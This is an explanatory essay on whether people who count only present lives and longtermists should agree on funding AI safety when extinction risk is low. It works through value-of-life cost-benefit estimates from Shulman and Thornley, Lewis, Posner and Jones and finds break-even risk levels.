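# AI safety when the risk is low: where concern for people alive today and longtermism part ways

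## What do the two views count, and why do they often agree about AI?

AI safety is the field of research and policy that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. The gravest harm that people in the field discuss is AI systems escaping human control and killing most or all of humanity. This would be bad for two separate reasons, both discussed in Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* Billions of people would die, and if nobody survived or civilisation never recovered, an enormous number of people who might have lived good lives would never exist.

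Some people care about AI safety only for the sake of people alive today, while others also care about future generations. This difference has often seemed not to matter in practice. In 2022, several writers argued that concern for people alive today is enough to justify work on AI safety, because the danger is both large and close. If the danger is small, it is much less obvious that the two groups should want the same thing. How much they disagree depends on what each group counts.

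### One event, two sums

Suppose an AI system kills everyone alive, about 8 billion people. On the present-person view, the loss is the years those people would otherwise have had and whatever they suffer before they die. Philosophers call this a person-affecting view because it judges how bad an event is by how bad it is for particular people. Such views come in many forms, and Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, remarks that it is not clear what they imply about extinction. The form that matters here is the simplest, which counts only the people now alive.

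Longtermism is the view that effects on the long-run future, including whether future generations exist, matter greatly to what people should do now. A longtermist counts the same 8 billion deaths and also counts the value of all the lives that would have followed.

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit that shows how far the two views can differ. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. With today's population, the first war would kill 7.92 billion people, and the second would kill 80 million more. Anyone who counts only present people has to say that the step from peace to the first war is about 99 times as bad as the step from the first war to the second. Parfit thought the second step was much worse, because civilisation is only a few thousand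 years old, the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and only the second war would rule out all of that future.

Cases like this require us to distinguish between an AI catastrophe, extinction and an existential catastrophe. An AI catastrophe is an AI-caused event that kills a large share of humanity. Researchers set different thresholds for this: forecasting studies use the death of 10% of people, while Shulman and Thornley use 5 billion deaths. Extinction is the death of everyone, with no successors. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Bostrom includes a civilisation that stagnates for good and one that reaches advanced technology in some irreparably bad form. A disaster from which humanity ever recovers, even after many millennia, is not an existential catastrophe.

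So the categories overlap but are not identical. A disaster that killed 6 billion people and left the rest to rebuild would be a catastrophe by either cut-off, but it would not be existential. On the present-person view, it would be three quarters as bad as extinction. A permanent worldwide tyranny, one of Greaves's examples, could be existential even if it took power without killing anyone. The death of everyone at the hands of AI would normally fall under all three headings, though Greaves points out that the long-run loss might be small if the AI went on to create large numbers of flourishing beings of some other kind.

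Nobody knows whether any of this will happen, so both sides need a way to weigh uncertain outcomes. The usual method is to calculate expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of saving 8 billion lives has an expected value of 80 million lives.

### The agreement argument

By early 2022, effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good, was increasingly presenting its work as longtermism. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022) thought this unhelpful in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, a post on the movement's discussion forum. He cited a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave a 10% chance of transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did) by 2031, and a 50% chance by 2052. If those dates are right and the AI turns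 out hostile to human interests, it might kill anyone now under about 50, along with everyone they know. Someone who believes this has reason to worry about AI without considering people in the distant future.

Alexander then argued that longtermists do sometimes reach different conclusions from thoughtful people with shorter horizons, but rarely in ways that affect practice. He had to invent a clear example, in which someone can either lift 1 billion people out of poverty for certain or remove a 1% chance of a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million deaths averted, and a person who counts only the living is indifferent. A longtermist strongly prefers to prevent the war. Alexander rightly objected to his own example that nobody is ever in a position to rescue a billion people from poverty with certainty.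 But the disagreement depends little on certainty, since any rival use of the money that came close to a tie on present lives would divide the two people in the same way.

The journalist Matthew Yglesias (2022) made the argument for general readers in *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*. He observed that people who worry about AI say there is a significant chance that current research will lead to human extinction within 20 to 40 years. He argued that this claim is very controversial, but that adding that someone should try hard to prevent extinction does not make it more so. He compared it with the discovery, during a bed-net programme, of a malaria parasite likely to wipe out humanity within the lifetime of people now alive. The task would be to convince others that the parasite was real, and their moral outlook would hardly matter.

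This argument is much less persuasive to readers who reject the forecast, as people sympathetic to it have acknowledged. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, had made nearly the same case two months before Alexander, in *Simplify EA pitches to "holy shit, x-risk"* (2022). He held that a 1% chance of AI causing extinction within his lifetime was enough to justify the work without any appeal to longtermism. But he added that the moral claims he was setting aside might become much more important for anyone who rejects such numbers. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote in *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented* (2022) that he backed work on AI risk mostly because he thought the risks very big and very neglected, and that he was "less sold" on it if they were very small. The philosopher William MacAskill, a leading advocate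 of longtermism, warned in a comment under Alexander's post that any agreement between the two camps was fragile, because more money for the field or a change in the evidence about risk could end it.

Van der Merwe and Stafforini (2022) gave a different reply in *Future Matters #1*, a newsletter that also appeared on the forum. They pointed out that Alexander's preferred label, existential risk, refers to the long-term future just as much as longtermism does, since the term means a risk to humanity's long-term potential. The threats to that potential are disproportionately near-term even though most of the value at stake lies far in the future, so a longtermist can be in as much of a hurry as anyone. An AI takeover ten years from now would endanger both present people and the far future, whereas one 150 years from now would endanger most of the same future but, barring great advances in medicine,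 nobody alive today. The reply does not address Alexander's claim that a near and likely danger gives present people reason enough to act, but it implies that calling AI a short-term risk leaves open how much of the case for acting depends on future generations.

### What agreement depends on

The comparison reduces to two lines. Let N be the number of people alive today who would die in the catastrophe. Let F be the value of the future that would be lost with them, measured in the same units, and let d be the amount by which some action lowers the probability of the catastrophe. This is an absolute fall, in percentage points: cutting a 1% risk by a tenth gives a d of 0.1 percentage points. The action is then worth

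d × N on the present-person view, and

d × (N + F) to a longtermist.

The second figure is 1 + F/N times the first, whatever the value of d. Two people who disagree completely about future generations will therefore rank projects in the same order, as long as the projects only lower the chance of the same event. This part of the argument for agreement holds at any level of risk. It fails for projects that protect the future but save few people now, such as a refuge from which survivors could restart civilisation.

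The two people can disagree about how much to spend on AI safety, and so about whether it beats some other good cause. A donor with $1 billion could instead save about 222,000 people at $4,500 each, GiveWell's estimate for global health work in 2022. To match that on the present-person view, a safety programme has to lower the risk of everyone dying by about 0.0028 percentage points. If the risk is 10%, the programme must remove one part in 3,600 of it. If the risk is 0.1%, it must remove one part in 36, which would be hard for one programme to achieve. If the risk is 0.001%, the donor should fund global health work, because even eliminating the risk would save only 80,000 lives in expectation. For a longtermist, the required reduction is smaller by a factor of 1 + F/N, which exceeds a million on Bostrom's most conservative estimate of the future.

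The two views therefore agree on funding AI safety ahead of other causes only if the catastrophe is probable enough, would come early enough to strike people now alive, and can be made less probable by spending money. The last condition matters most but gets the least attention in the argument that the views agree. The value of an action depends on d, the amount by which it lowers the probability of catastrophe. The size of the risk only sets an upper limit on d, since no programme can remove more risk than there is. A large risk that nobody knows how to reduce therefore justifies less spending than a small one that can be reduced cheaply.

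In *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2022) estimated the cost per present life saved. He divided a programme's cost by the number of present lives it would save in expectation, which is population times d. For AI, he assumed a 10% risk this century and 30 years of spending, and used an estimate from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that another $100 million a year would cut the risk by 1%. He read that as 1% of the risk, so $3 billion would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points, at $375 per life. For engineered pandemics, he assumed a 3% risk and used a published estimate of $250 billion for the same proportional cut, or about $104,000 per life. This is some 278 times the figure for AI. The difference in risk accounts for a factor of about three, and the difference in the assumed cost of reducing it accounts for a factor of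 83.

Neither figure is reliable. The pandemic estimate was conservative, according to Lifland's source, and his own best guess was $1,000 per life. He thought many of his numbers could be wrong by a factor of 10 or even 100. He therefore concluded only that, counting just people alive today, reducing existential risk looks roughly as good as the best global health and animal welfare work, so giving it strong priority may require caring about future people.

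Alexander and Lifland differ most sharply on d. Alexander reckoned that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth 7,000 lives, which would cost about $30 million to save through good charities, and he thought $30 million spent on existential risk could probably buy a much larger reduction than that. Lifland found this far from obvious. At the same rate, a reduction of 0.01 percentage points would cost $3 billion, which is only three times what one proposed fund was aiming to pay, a difference well within the range of error. Neither had measured anything. A commenter under Nanda's post made the more basic objection that a 1% risk is no reason to act without a good plan for lowering it, and that people in the field disagree about whether most alignment research lowers it at all. Some fear that careless work raises the risk, in which case d is negative.

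Returns also fall as spending grows. One commenter on Lifland's post guessed that further donations would achieve 10 to 100 times less per dollar than the first billion. That would raise the $375 figure to between $3,750 and $37,500 per life, which runs from just below GiveWell's cost per life to far above it. Yglesias, answering Lifland, used diminishing returns to argue that the contest between causes was somewhat unreal, since he had never heard of anyone who needed only another $75 million to carry out a plan likely to avert extinction. This is a reasonable remark about philanthropy in 2022, but if the next dollar buys almost no reduction in risk, a donor who counts only present people should send it elsewhere, whereas a longtermist may still find the tiny reduction worth buying.

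The later a catastrophe happens, the smaller the present-person sum. Lifland multiplied a century's worth of risk by the whole current population. Another commenter objected that this overstates the case, because over a century future people gradually replace those now alive. N is largest for a catastrophe next year and falls towards zero for one in 2120.

A participant in the discussion of Alexander's post suggested that a one in a thousand risk over thirty years would still make AI an extremely important problem for a longtermist, while the argument from present lives needs a risk of something like 1% or tens of percent. He gave no calculation for that second threshold. The right threshold varies with the cost of reducing the risk and the cost of saving a life by other means. The donor above could save a life for $4,500, but a government that spends millions of dollars to prevent one death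 among its own citizens can justify paying for much smaller reductions in risk. This is why Shulman and Thornley can argue for far more public spending on catastrophic risk without counting future generations.

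## How small a reduction in risk is worth paying for if only people alive today count?

Governments put a price on small reductions in the risk of death whenever they write a road safety rule or limit a pollutant. This price, called the value of a statistical life, is the sum a government will spend to prevent one expected death. Shulman and Thornley apply the figure that American agencies use for traffic and pollution to catastrophes that would kill billions.

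The figure comes from what people will pay to make their own deaths slightly less likely, and is not an estimate of what a person is worth. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,180 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $11.8 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life in this group is $11.8 million. Economists sometimes ask people what they would pay. They also infer it from behaviour, such as how much extra employers must pay for dangerous work or what customers spend on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets. American agencies rely mostly on wages, while European ones tend to ask people.

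The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) values a statistical life at $11.8 million for 2021 and, after adjustments for prices and incomes, $14.2 million for 2025. Because the estimates are uncertain, the department also gave a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million for 2021. Shulman and Thornley use the bottom of that range.

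This way of valuing safety suits the present-person view because it starts from what living people want for themselves. It is narrower, though, since a government normally counts only its own citizens. The United States has about 330 million people, roughly 4% of those an AI catastrophe could kill.

### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

Shulman and Thornley propose that the US government spend ten years reducing the risk from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, at a cost of less than $400 billion. The items they list add up to $319.6 billion, almost all of it for pandemics. About $176 billion would fund the biodefence plans in the Biden administration's 2023 budget for ten years instead of five, and $122 billion would fund a national system to monitor waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. They allow up to $10 billion for nuclear measures and up to $10 billion for AI safety research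 and governance.

They assume that over the decade the whole programme would lower the probability of a catastrophe with at least 5 billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people over that period, so if everyone is equally exposed, an American's chance of dying in such an event is at least 5 in 9. Cutting the risk of the event by 0.1 points therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.

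At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $3,850 for every American. Government analysts value a future benefit less than the same benefit now, and Shulman and Thornley use the highest official discount rate, 7% a year. They also assume the government pays the whole cost at the start and gets the whole benefit at the end of the decade. Dividing $1.27 trillion by 1.07 to the tenth power (about 1.97) leaves $646 billion, which is about 1.6 times the programme's cost.

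Some of the Americans it would save in ten years' time are not yet born. Shulman and Thornley calculate that 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive in 2025, which reduces the benefit to $517 billion. This is the right number for someone who counts only people alive today, and it still exceeds the cost.

The benefit is proportional to the cut in risk, so the same numbers give the smallest cut that would justify the spending. If a cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, then any cut above 0.062 points is worth $400 billion. The AI part costs a fortieth as much, so it breaks even at about 0.0015 points, or a chance of roughly 1 in 65,000 of averting a catastrophe. The table shows how these thresholds change under other valuations that Shulman and Thornley consider. The last two rows value years of life instead of lives, using the quality-adjusted life-year, a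 unit from health economics equal to one year in full health.

| Valuation | Worth of a 0.1-point cut | Break-even cut for $400 billion | Break-even cut for $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7 million a life, 7% discount rate | $646 billion | 0.062 points | 0.0015 points |
| The same, only Americans alive in 2025 | $517 billion | 0.077 points | 0.0019 points |
| $11.8 million a life, 3% discount rate | $1.61 trillion | 0.025 points | 0.0006 points |
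| $100,000 a life-year, 7% discount rate | $412 billion | 0.097 points | 0.0024 points |
| $50,000 a life-year, 7% discount rate | $206 billion | 0.19 points | 0.0049 points |

On the last row, a programme that reduced risk by 0.1 points would fail. Analysts often cite $50,000 as the most an American health programme should pay for a year of healthy life, but Shulman and Thornley point out that the number dates from the mid-1990s and nobody has updated it for inflation or growth. They have a good case for the higher figure, but the full programme passes only narrowly even at $100,000. The AI part needs only a tiny effect to pass on every row.

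The calculation also leaves out some benefits. A programme that prevents 5 billion deaths would probably prevent some smaller disasters too. It would also protect foreigners as well as Americans, so other governments might help pay for it. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion measure that achieves the same 0.1-point reduction in risk. On their cautious assumptions, it would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that split the cost.

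*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2014) argues that simple cost-benefit analysis breaks down when a society faces several possible catastrophes at once. Funding every project to avert them could be a mistake even if each project would be worth its cost alone. This matters most when the projects together take a large share of national income. At $400 billion over ten years, the programme would cost each American about $120 a year, so the problem seems unlikely to overturn the result here.

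### Would the programme cut the risk by 0.1 points?

The weakest part of the argument is its first step, the assumption that the programme reduces the risk by 0.1 percentage points. The remaining steps are arithmetic or standard practice.

Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds, each consistent with what we know about our own. They claim that the programme would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar but acknowledge that a full defence would take more detail than their chapter has room for.

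Whether the bar is low depends on how many of the 1,000 worlds would face a catastrophe without the programme. Shulman and Thornley start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics, and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Spread evenly over the century, these imply a risk of about 1.85% per decade. So 18 or 19 of the 1,000 worlds face a catastrophe, and the programme has to save one of them, which does seem modest for $400 billion. Shulman and Thornley's own best estimate, a cut of 0.5 percentage points, would mean saving five of the 18 or 19, and is much less obviously right.

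Now suppose the risk of catastrophe is only one in 1,000. The programme would have to eliminate that risk entirely to achieve a reduction of 0.1 percentage points. If the risk were below about one in 1,600, even a perfect programme would cost more than it was worth on the main valuation. The claim of a 1-in-1,000 reduction therefore depends on the risk being fairly high, as well as on how well the programme works.

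There is little direct evidence about how well this spending would work. Shulman and Thornley concede that experts disagree about the likely effects of the nuclear measures. They can defend the pandemic spending separately, without forecasting an unprecedented disaster. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so cutting the annual chance of another pandemic as bad by 0.2 percentage points is worth up to $32 billion a year. The pandemic measures cost less than that. Pandemics of this size seem to happen about once a century, a risk of 1% a year, so the measures would need to prevent a fifth of them to achieve that cut.

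Nobody can argue for the AI spending in the same way, because there is no record of AI disasters on that scale from which to estimate a frequency. Shulman and Thornley also don't estimate separately how much of the 0.1 points would come from AI safety. It helps their case that the AI money has to achieve so little. If Ord's 10% is right and the risk is constant over time, the AI risk is about 1.05% this decade, and spending $10 billion breaks even if it removes 1/680 of that risk. Shulman and Thornley put existing spending on AI catastrophe risk at less than $100 million a year, so the new money would multiply it by at least ten. It would be surprising if that much extra work removed less than 1/680 of the risk, unless safety research is close to useless or harmful. But if the risk were a hundred times smaller, the same $10 billion would have to remove about 15% of it, and we should not be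 confident that it would.

### Earlier calculations by Posner and Matheny

Before Shulman and Thornley, Richard Posner, an American federal judge, treated the end of the world as a cost-benefit problem in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. Parson (2007) explains in *The Big One*, a long review of the book, that Posner often divided annual spending on preventing a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause. The result is the annual probability at which that spending would equal the expected loss. If the real probability was much higher, Posner concluded that governments were spending too little.

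For an asteroid large enough to kill everyone, he multiplied 6 billion deaths by $50,000 to get $300 trillion. He then doubled that to account for people who would never be born. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an article on the legal problem of dangerous physics experiments, quotes him as calling this a "crude adjustment". Against a loss of $600 trillion, the $4 million that governments were then spending each year implied a probability of roughly 1 in 100 million. That is close to the actual rate of such strikes, so the spending looked about right.

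Posner got a very different answer for a smaller asteroid, about 2 kilometres across, that would kill 1.5 billion people. He valued each life at $2 million and did not double the loss, because humanity would survive. The loss was $3 quadrillion, which made the implied probability about 1 in 800 million, whereas the estimated probability was 1 in 250,000. So his clearest case for spending more counted only the living. According to Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, a report of a talk he gave on the book, he also counted only living Americans when he estimated the loss from a bioterrorist attack at $7 million for each of 100 million deaths, plus $300 trillion for pain and suffering.

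The price of $50,000 a life is hard to defend. Posner reached it by taking the usual value of a few million dollars and cutting it a hundredfold for any risk below one in a million, and Parson found none of his reasons for the cut persuasive. The cut oddly implies that the death of all 6 billion people is one fifth as bad as the death of 1.5 billion. At $2 million a life, the extinction of the people then alive would be a loss of $12 quadrillion, and the risk from the large asteroid would justify much more spending, even without counting future generations.

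Parson's other main objection is that Posner compared total spending with total loss, without asking what the next dollar would achieve. Shulman and Thornley avoid this mistake by stating how much they expect spending to reduce the risk, though they have to assume that figure.

Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, estimated the cost-effectiveness of defending the Earth against extinction-level asteroids. He counted all future human lives in the value of preventing extinction, so his main argument is longtermist. Shulman and Thornley object to judging such an estimate by governments' cost thresholds, since most voters would not accept the resulting spending. But Matheny also considered the case in which humanity had only about one generation left anyway. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) quotes his conclusion that, even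 then, ordinary values of a statistical life would justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year on asteroid defence. The article also reports a calculation that values all future lives at $50,000 each and arrives at $750 trillion a year, more than nine times the size of the world economy.

### Why a charity faces a higher bar

To compete with global health for a donor's money, AI safety has to save lives for a few thousand dollars each, not several million. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, updated in September 2025, lists four programmes with their average cost per life saved: $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for preventive malaria medicine, $4,500 for cash incentives for childhood vaccination, and $5,500 for bed nets. Using a round $5,000 as the benchmark slightly favours AI safety, because it is towards the top of this range.

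If Shulman and Thornley's programme cuts the risk of 5 billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points, it saves 5 million lives worldwide at $80,000 each, which is 16 times the donor's bar. Even with a cut of 0.5 points, the cost is $16,000 a life, about three times the bar. The US government counts only American lives, so the 0.1-point cut costs $2.2 million for each life it counts, well below the $7 million it is willing to pay before discounting. To match the charities, the $10 billion for AI would have to save 2 million lives. That requires a cut of 0.04 points, about 26 times the cut that satisfies the government's test.

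The charity bar is a fair test for a foundation with a few hundred million dollars, and probably for one with a few billion, but not for a national budget. From 2009 to 2024, GiveWell directed about $1.45 billion to its current top charities, and it estimates that this money will save about 340,000 lives. There is no reason to think that anyone could spend $400 billion on the same programmes at the same cost per life.

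An illustrative example shows what the bar implies about the level of risk. Suppose that $1 billion spent on AI safety would remove one thousandth of the risk that AI kills all 8 billion people now alive. The fraction is made up, and nothing about AI safety research establishes it. With p as the probability of catastrophe, the cost of each expected life saved is

$1 billion ÷ (p × 0.001 × 8 billion).

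If p is 10%, the money lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points and saves 800,000 lives in expectation. Each life costs $1,250, about a third of the price of GiveWell's cheapest programme. The cost rises to $12,500 if p is 1%, and to $125,000 if p is 0.1%. The break-even risk is 2.5%, at which the cost is $5,000. Below that, a donor who counts only people alive today should give to the charities instead.

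The break-even risk depends directly on the made-up fraction of the risk that $1 billion would remove. If that fraction were a hundredth, the break-even risk would fall to 0.25%, and if it were a ten-thousandth, it would rise to 25%. The choice of charity for comparison matters much less. The break-even risk is 3.6% with GiveWell's cheapest programme and 2.3% with its most expensive. The US government, counting only American deaths at $7 million each and ignoring delay, would break even at about 0.04%. If the risk is between 0.04% and 2.5%, the project is a good use of American taxes but a poor use of a donation, even though neither the government nor the donor gives any weight to future generations.

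This example assumes that spending removes a fixed share of the risk, while Shulman and Thornley assume that it removes a fixed number of percentage points. The difference matters when the risk is low. If spending removes a fixed share, the number of lives saved falls in proportion to the risk. If it removed a fixed number of points, it would save the same number of lives at any level of risk at least that large, which is hard to believe of a research programme.

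### Lewis's estimate and the price of a percentage point

*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (Lewis, 2018) gives the best-known estimate, though a rough one, of what reducing existential risk is worth to people alive today. Lewis began with 7.6 billion people of average age 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. If everyone died tomorrow, each would lose 32.5 years on average, or 247 billion years in all. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction from all causes over the century, spread evenly at 0.01% a year, and that $1 billion would remove a hundredth of one year's risk. After allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, he estimated a cost of $1,500 to $26,000 per year of life saved, with a mean of $9,200.

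That mean probably understates the case. Lewis also reported that $1 billion would save about 330,000 years of life in expectation, or about $3,000 per year of life. The mean is higher because averaging the cost per year across scenarios gives great weight to those where the money achieves almost nothing. A donor who wants to save as many years as possible in expectation should use the lower figure.

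Lewis's conclusion holds on either figure. He thought reducing existential risk was a good buy for people who count only the living, better than much of rich countries' health care spending, but not the best. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) puts the cost of the best global health work at about $100 per year of life, so Lewis's estimate is 30 to 90 times as high. Lewis added that someone who thought the risk unusually high, or unusually easy to reduce, could reasonably disagree.

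Lewis's assumption about what money can achieve has little support. He borrowed it from Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. In their model of biosecurity spending, as Thorstad describes it, a stylised investment of $250 billion produces a 1% relative reduction in risk. Lewis assumed that $100 billion over the century would achieve the same proportional reduction, and applied it to extinction from any cause.

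Commenters on *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* on the Effective Altruism Forum had used much more favourable numbers. One had earlier assumed a 1 in 10 chance that AI kills everyone within 50 years, and that $1 billion would cut that risk by 1% in relative terms, which comes to $125 per life saved. Another had worked on a model in which employing 10,000 researchers for ten years, at £50,000 a year each, would lower total existential risk by one percentage point. The cost in that model was about £2 per year of healthy life, though the commenter now thought the true cost should be at least 10 to 100 times higher.

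These estimates are easier to compare as the cost of reducing risk by one percentage point. The table includes Lifland's AI estimate, in which spending $3 billion reduces risk by 0.1 percentage points.

| Estimate | Risk it concerns | Assumed effect | Price of one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis, basic inputs | Extinction from any cause, in one year | $1 billion for 0.0001 points | $10 trillion |
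| Shulman and Thornley, cautious | Nuclear war, pandemics and AI, in a decade | $400 billion for 0.1 points | $4 trillion |
| Shulman and Thornley, best estimate | The same | $400 billion for 0.5 points | $800 billion |
| Illustrative example at 10% risk | AI | $1 billion for 0.01 points | $100 billion |
| Lifland | AI, this century | $3 billion for 0.1 points | $30 billion |
| First commenter | AI, within 50 years | $1 billion for 0.1 points | $10 billion |
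| Second commenter's model | All existential risk by 2050 | £5 billion for 1 point | £5 billion |

If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, reducing its risk by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation, and a donor who can save a life elsewhere for $5,000 should pay up to $400 billion for that reduction. The estimated costs for AI alone are all below this, and those for several dangers together are mostly above it. The AI figures may be lower because so few people had worked on the problem. They are also guesses, two of them by people explaining why they favoured the cause, and none is based on an observed reduction in risk from safety research.

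The AI prices in the table all assume a 10% risk. If the risk were 0.1% and the same money removed the same share of it, each price would be a hundred times higher. Lifland's would become $3 trillion a point and the first commenter's $1 trillion, both too high for the donor.

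## At what level of risk does large spending stop being worthwhile?

The calculations so far compare the benefits of a programme of fixed size with its cost. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) asked instead how large the budget should be. In his model, the best budget falls to zero when the risk is low enough. For his main results, he sets the term for future generations to zero. Those results therefore count only people now alive and give a break-even risk for the present-person view.

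### The model

A typical American divides income y between consumption c and spending on AI safety x. The model has one period, T years long, at the end of which AI either kills everyone or does not. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V.

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming c, δ(x) is the probability of extinction if everyone spends x, V is the value of the life that follows if humanity survives, and β discounts that value because it lies in the future. At the best budget, one more dollar of safety spending costs as much satisfaction today as it adds in expected future life:

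u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V.

The left side is what the person gives up by not consuming the dollar. The right side is the fall in risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of surviving.

To use this condition, Jones needs a formula for how spending affects risk. He assumes

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

With no spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove only a share φ of it, and α determines how quickly the removable part shrinks as spending rises. Jones sets α using ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent a whole year's GDP on reducing it.

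In his baseline, Jones assumes that the risk is 1% over ten years and that half of it can be removed. He also assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%. He cites no evidence for either 50% figure, but he tests wide ranges around both.

The value of life has a firmer basis. Jones starts with the usual American figure of $10 million, which is about 180 times average annual consumption. He reduces it to $7.5 million because a 40-year-old with 40 years left will have only 30 left when the risk arrives. Discounting at about 1% a year brings this to roughly 122 years of average consumption.

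### What Jones found

At the baseline values, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best budget is 8.3% of GDP if the risk starts at 0.5%, and 23.2% if it starts at 2%. Jones also varied the other inputs one at a time. The lowest result was 5.9% of GDP, when spending can remove only a fifth of the risk.

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with random inputs. The risk ranged evenly from 0 to 2%, the removable share of it from 0 to 100%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of the runs, at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%, and somewhere in between in fewer than 2%. When he let the risk range up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP and the share of runs with no spending fell to 12.8%.

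The 8.1% figure is an average of the best budgets from separate runs, each of which assumes that society knows the true risk and the true effect of its spending. A government that doesn't know these things has to choose one budget for all the possible cases, and this average is not generally the right choice. The average is also of little use for judging spending at very low risks, because only one run in twenty starts from a risk of 0.1% or less.

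Policymakers have cited the large spending estimates more readily than the estimates of zero. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the minister Andrew Leigh, gives Jones's baseline as above 8% of GDP but leaves out the runs in which the best budget was zero. Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, includes those runs. Jones told him that he couldn't name the right amount, but that it was far more than current spending.

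### Solving for the cut-off

Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar costs more than it is worth. Jones writes this condition approximately as

ξ × T × WTP < 1.

Willingness to pay (WTP) is the expected value of the lives that the removable risk threatens, as a fraction of one year's GDP. At baseline, WTP is 1% × ½ × 120 = 0.6. The product is then ½ × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so Jones concludes that spending is worthwhile.

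He does not work out the risk at which the product equals 1, but it follows from his formula. Willingness to pay is proportional to the risk, so the product is 3 at a 1% risk and 1 at a risk of about 0.33% over the decade. That cut-off is slightly too high, because the approximation treats α as 5 when it is about 6.9. On an exponential curve, the first dollars achieve more than the average dollar in a year's GDP. With the exact α, the cut-off is about 0.24%.

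Both figures fit Jones's remark that the best budget would be zero if the risk were only 0.1%. The exact formula also reproduces his values of 15.8% and 8.3%.

In this model, a risk only slightly above the cut-off justifies an enormous programme. A risk of 0.26% justifies spending 1% of GDP a year, which Gilson puts at more than $310 billion, and a risk of 0.3% justifies 2.7%.

### Ten years of spending at one year's cost

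There is a problem with these cut-offs. Jones's formula counts the effect of ten years of spending but the cost of only one.

The baseline in Jones's slides from August 2025 is again that spending a year's GDP, about $86,000 per American, lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million a life, cutting a person's chance of dying by 0.25 percentage points is worth $25,000, so nobody who values life at that price should pay $86,000 for it. Yet the recommended spending of 15.8% of GDP for ten years adds up to more than one and a half years' GDP and lowers the risk by only a third of a percentage point.

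Jones's comparison mixes units. In the risk formula, setting x to 1 means spending all of GDP for the whole ten-year period, but the value of life is measured in years of consumption. He therefore compares the effect of a decade's spending with the sacrifice of one year's consumption. Measuring the value of life in decades of consumption divides it by ten, which lowers the product in his zero-spending condition from 3 to 0.3 and makes the best budget at a 1% risk zero.

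The formula depends on the risk multiplied by the value of life, so each result for a ten-year period now holds at ten times the risk. The cut-off becomes about 2.4%. Spending 8.3% of GDP requires a 5% risk, and spending 15.8% requires a 10% risk.

Earlier work that Jones co-wrote supports the same conclusion. In *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020) estimated that, for a mortality rate of 0.44%, society should give up at most 28% of one year's consumption to avoid the deaths from the pandemic. In Jones's AI model, when the risk is 0.5%, society spends 83% of a year's GDP over the decade to reduce it to 0.39%. That is about three times as much for a quarter of the reduction, and the fact that Covid mostly killed older people, who had fewer years to lose, cannot explain the difference.

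The table shows the cut-off under some of Jones's alternative assumptions. The second-to-last column uses his formula as published, and the last column uses it with every year's cost included.

| Assumption changed | Jones's best budget at 1% risk | Cut-off on his formula | Cut-off with all years' costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% of GDP | 0.24% | 2.4% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.59% | 5.9% |
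| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.73% | 7.3% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.10% | 1.0% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.47% | 4.7% |
| The danger comes in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.39% | 1.9% |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.20% | 3.9% |

A 0.1% risk justifies no spending in any row, on either version of the formula.

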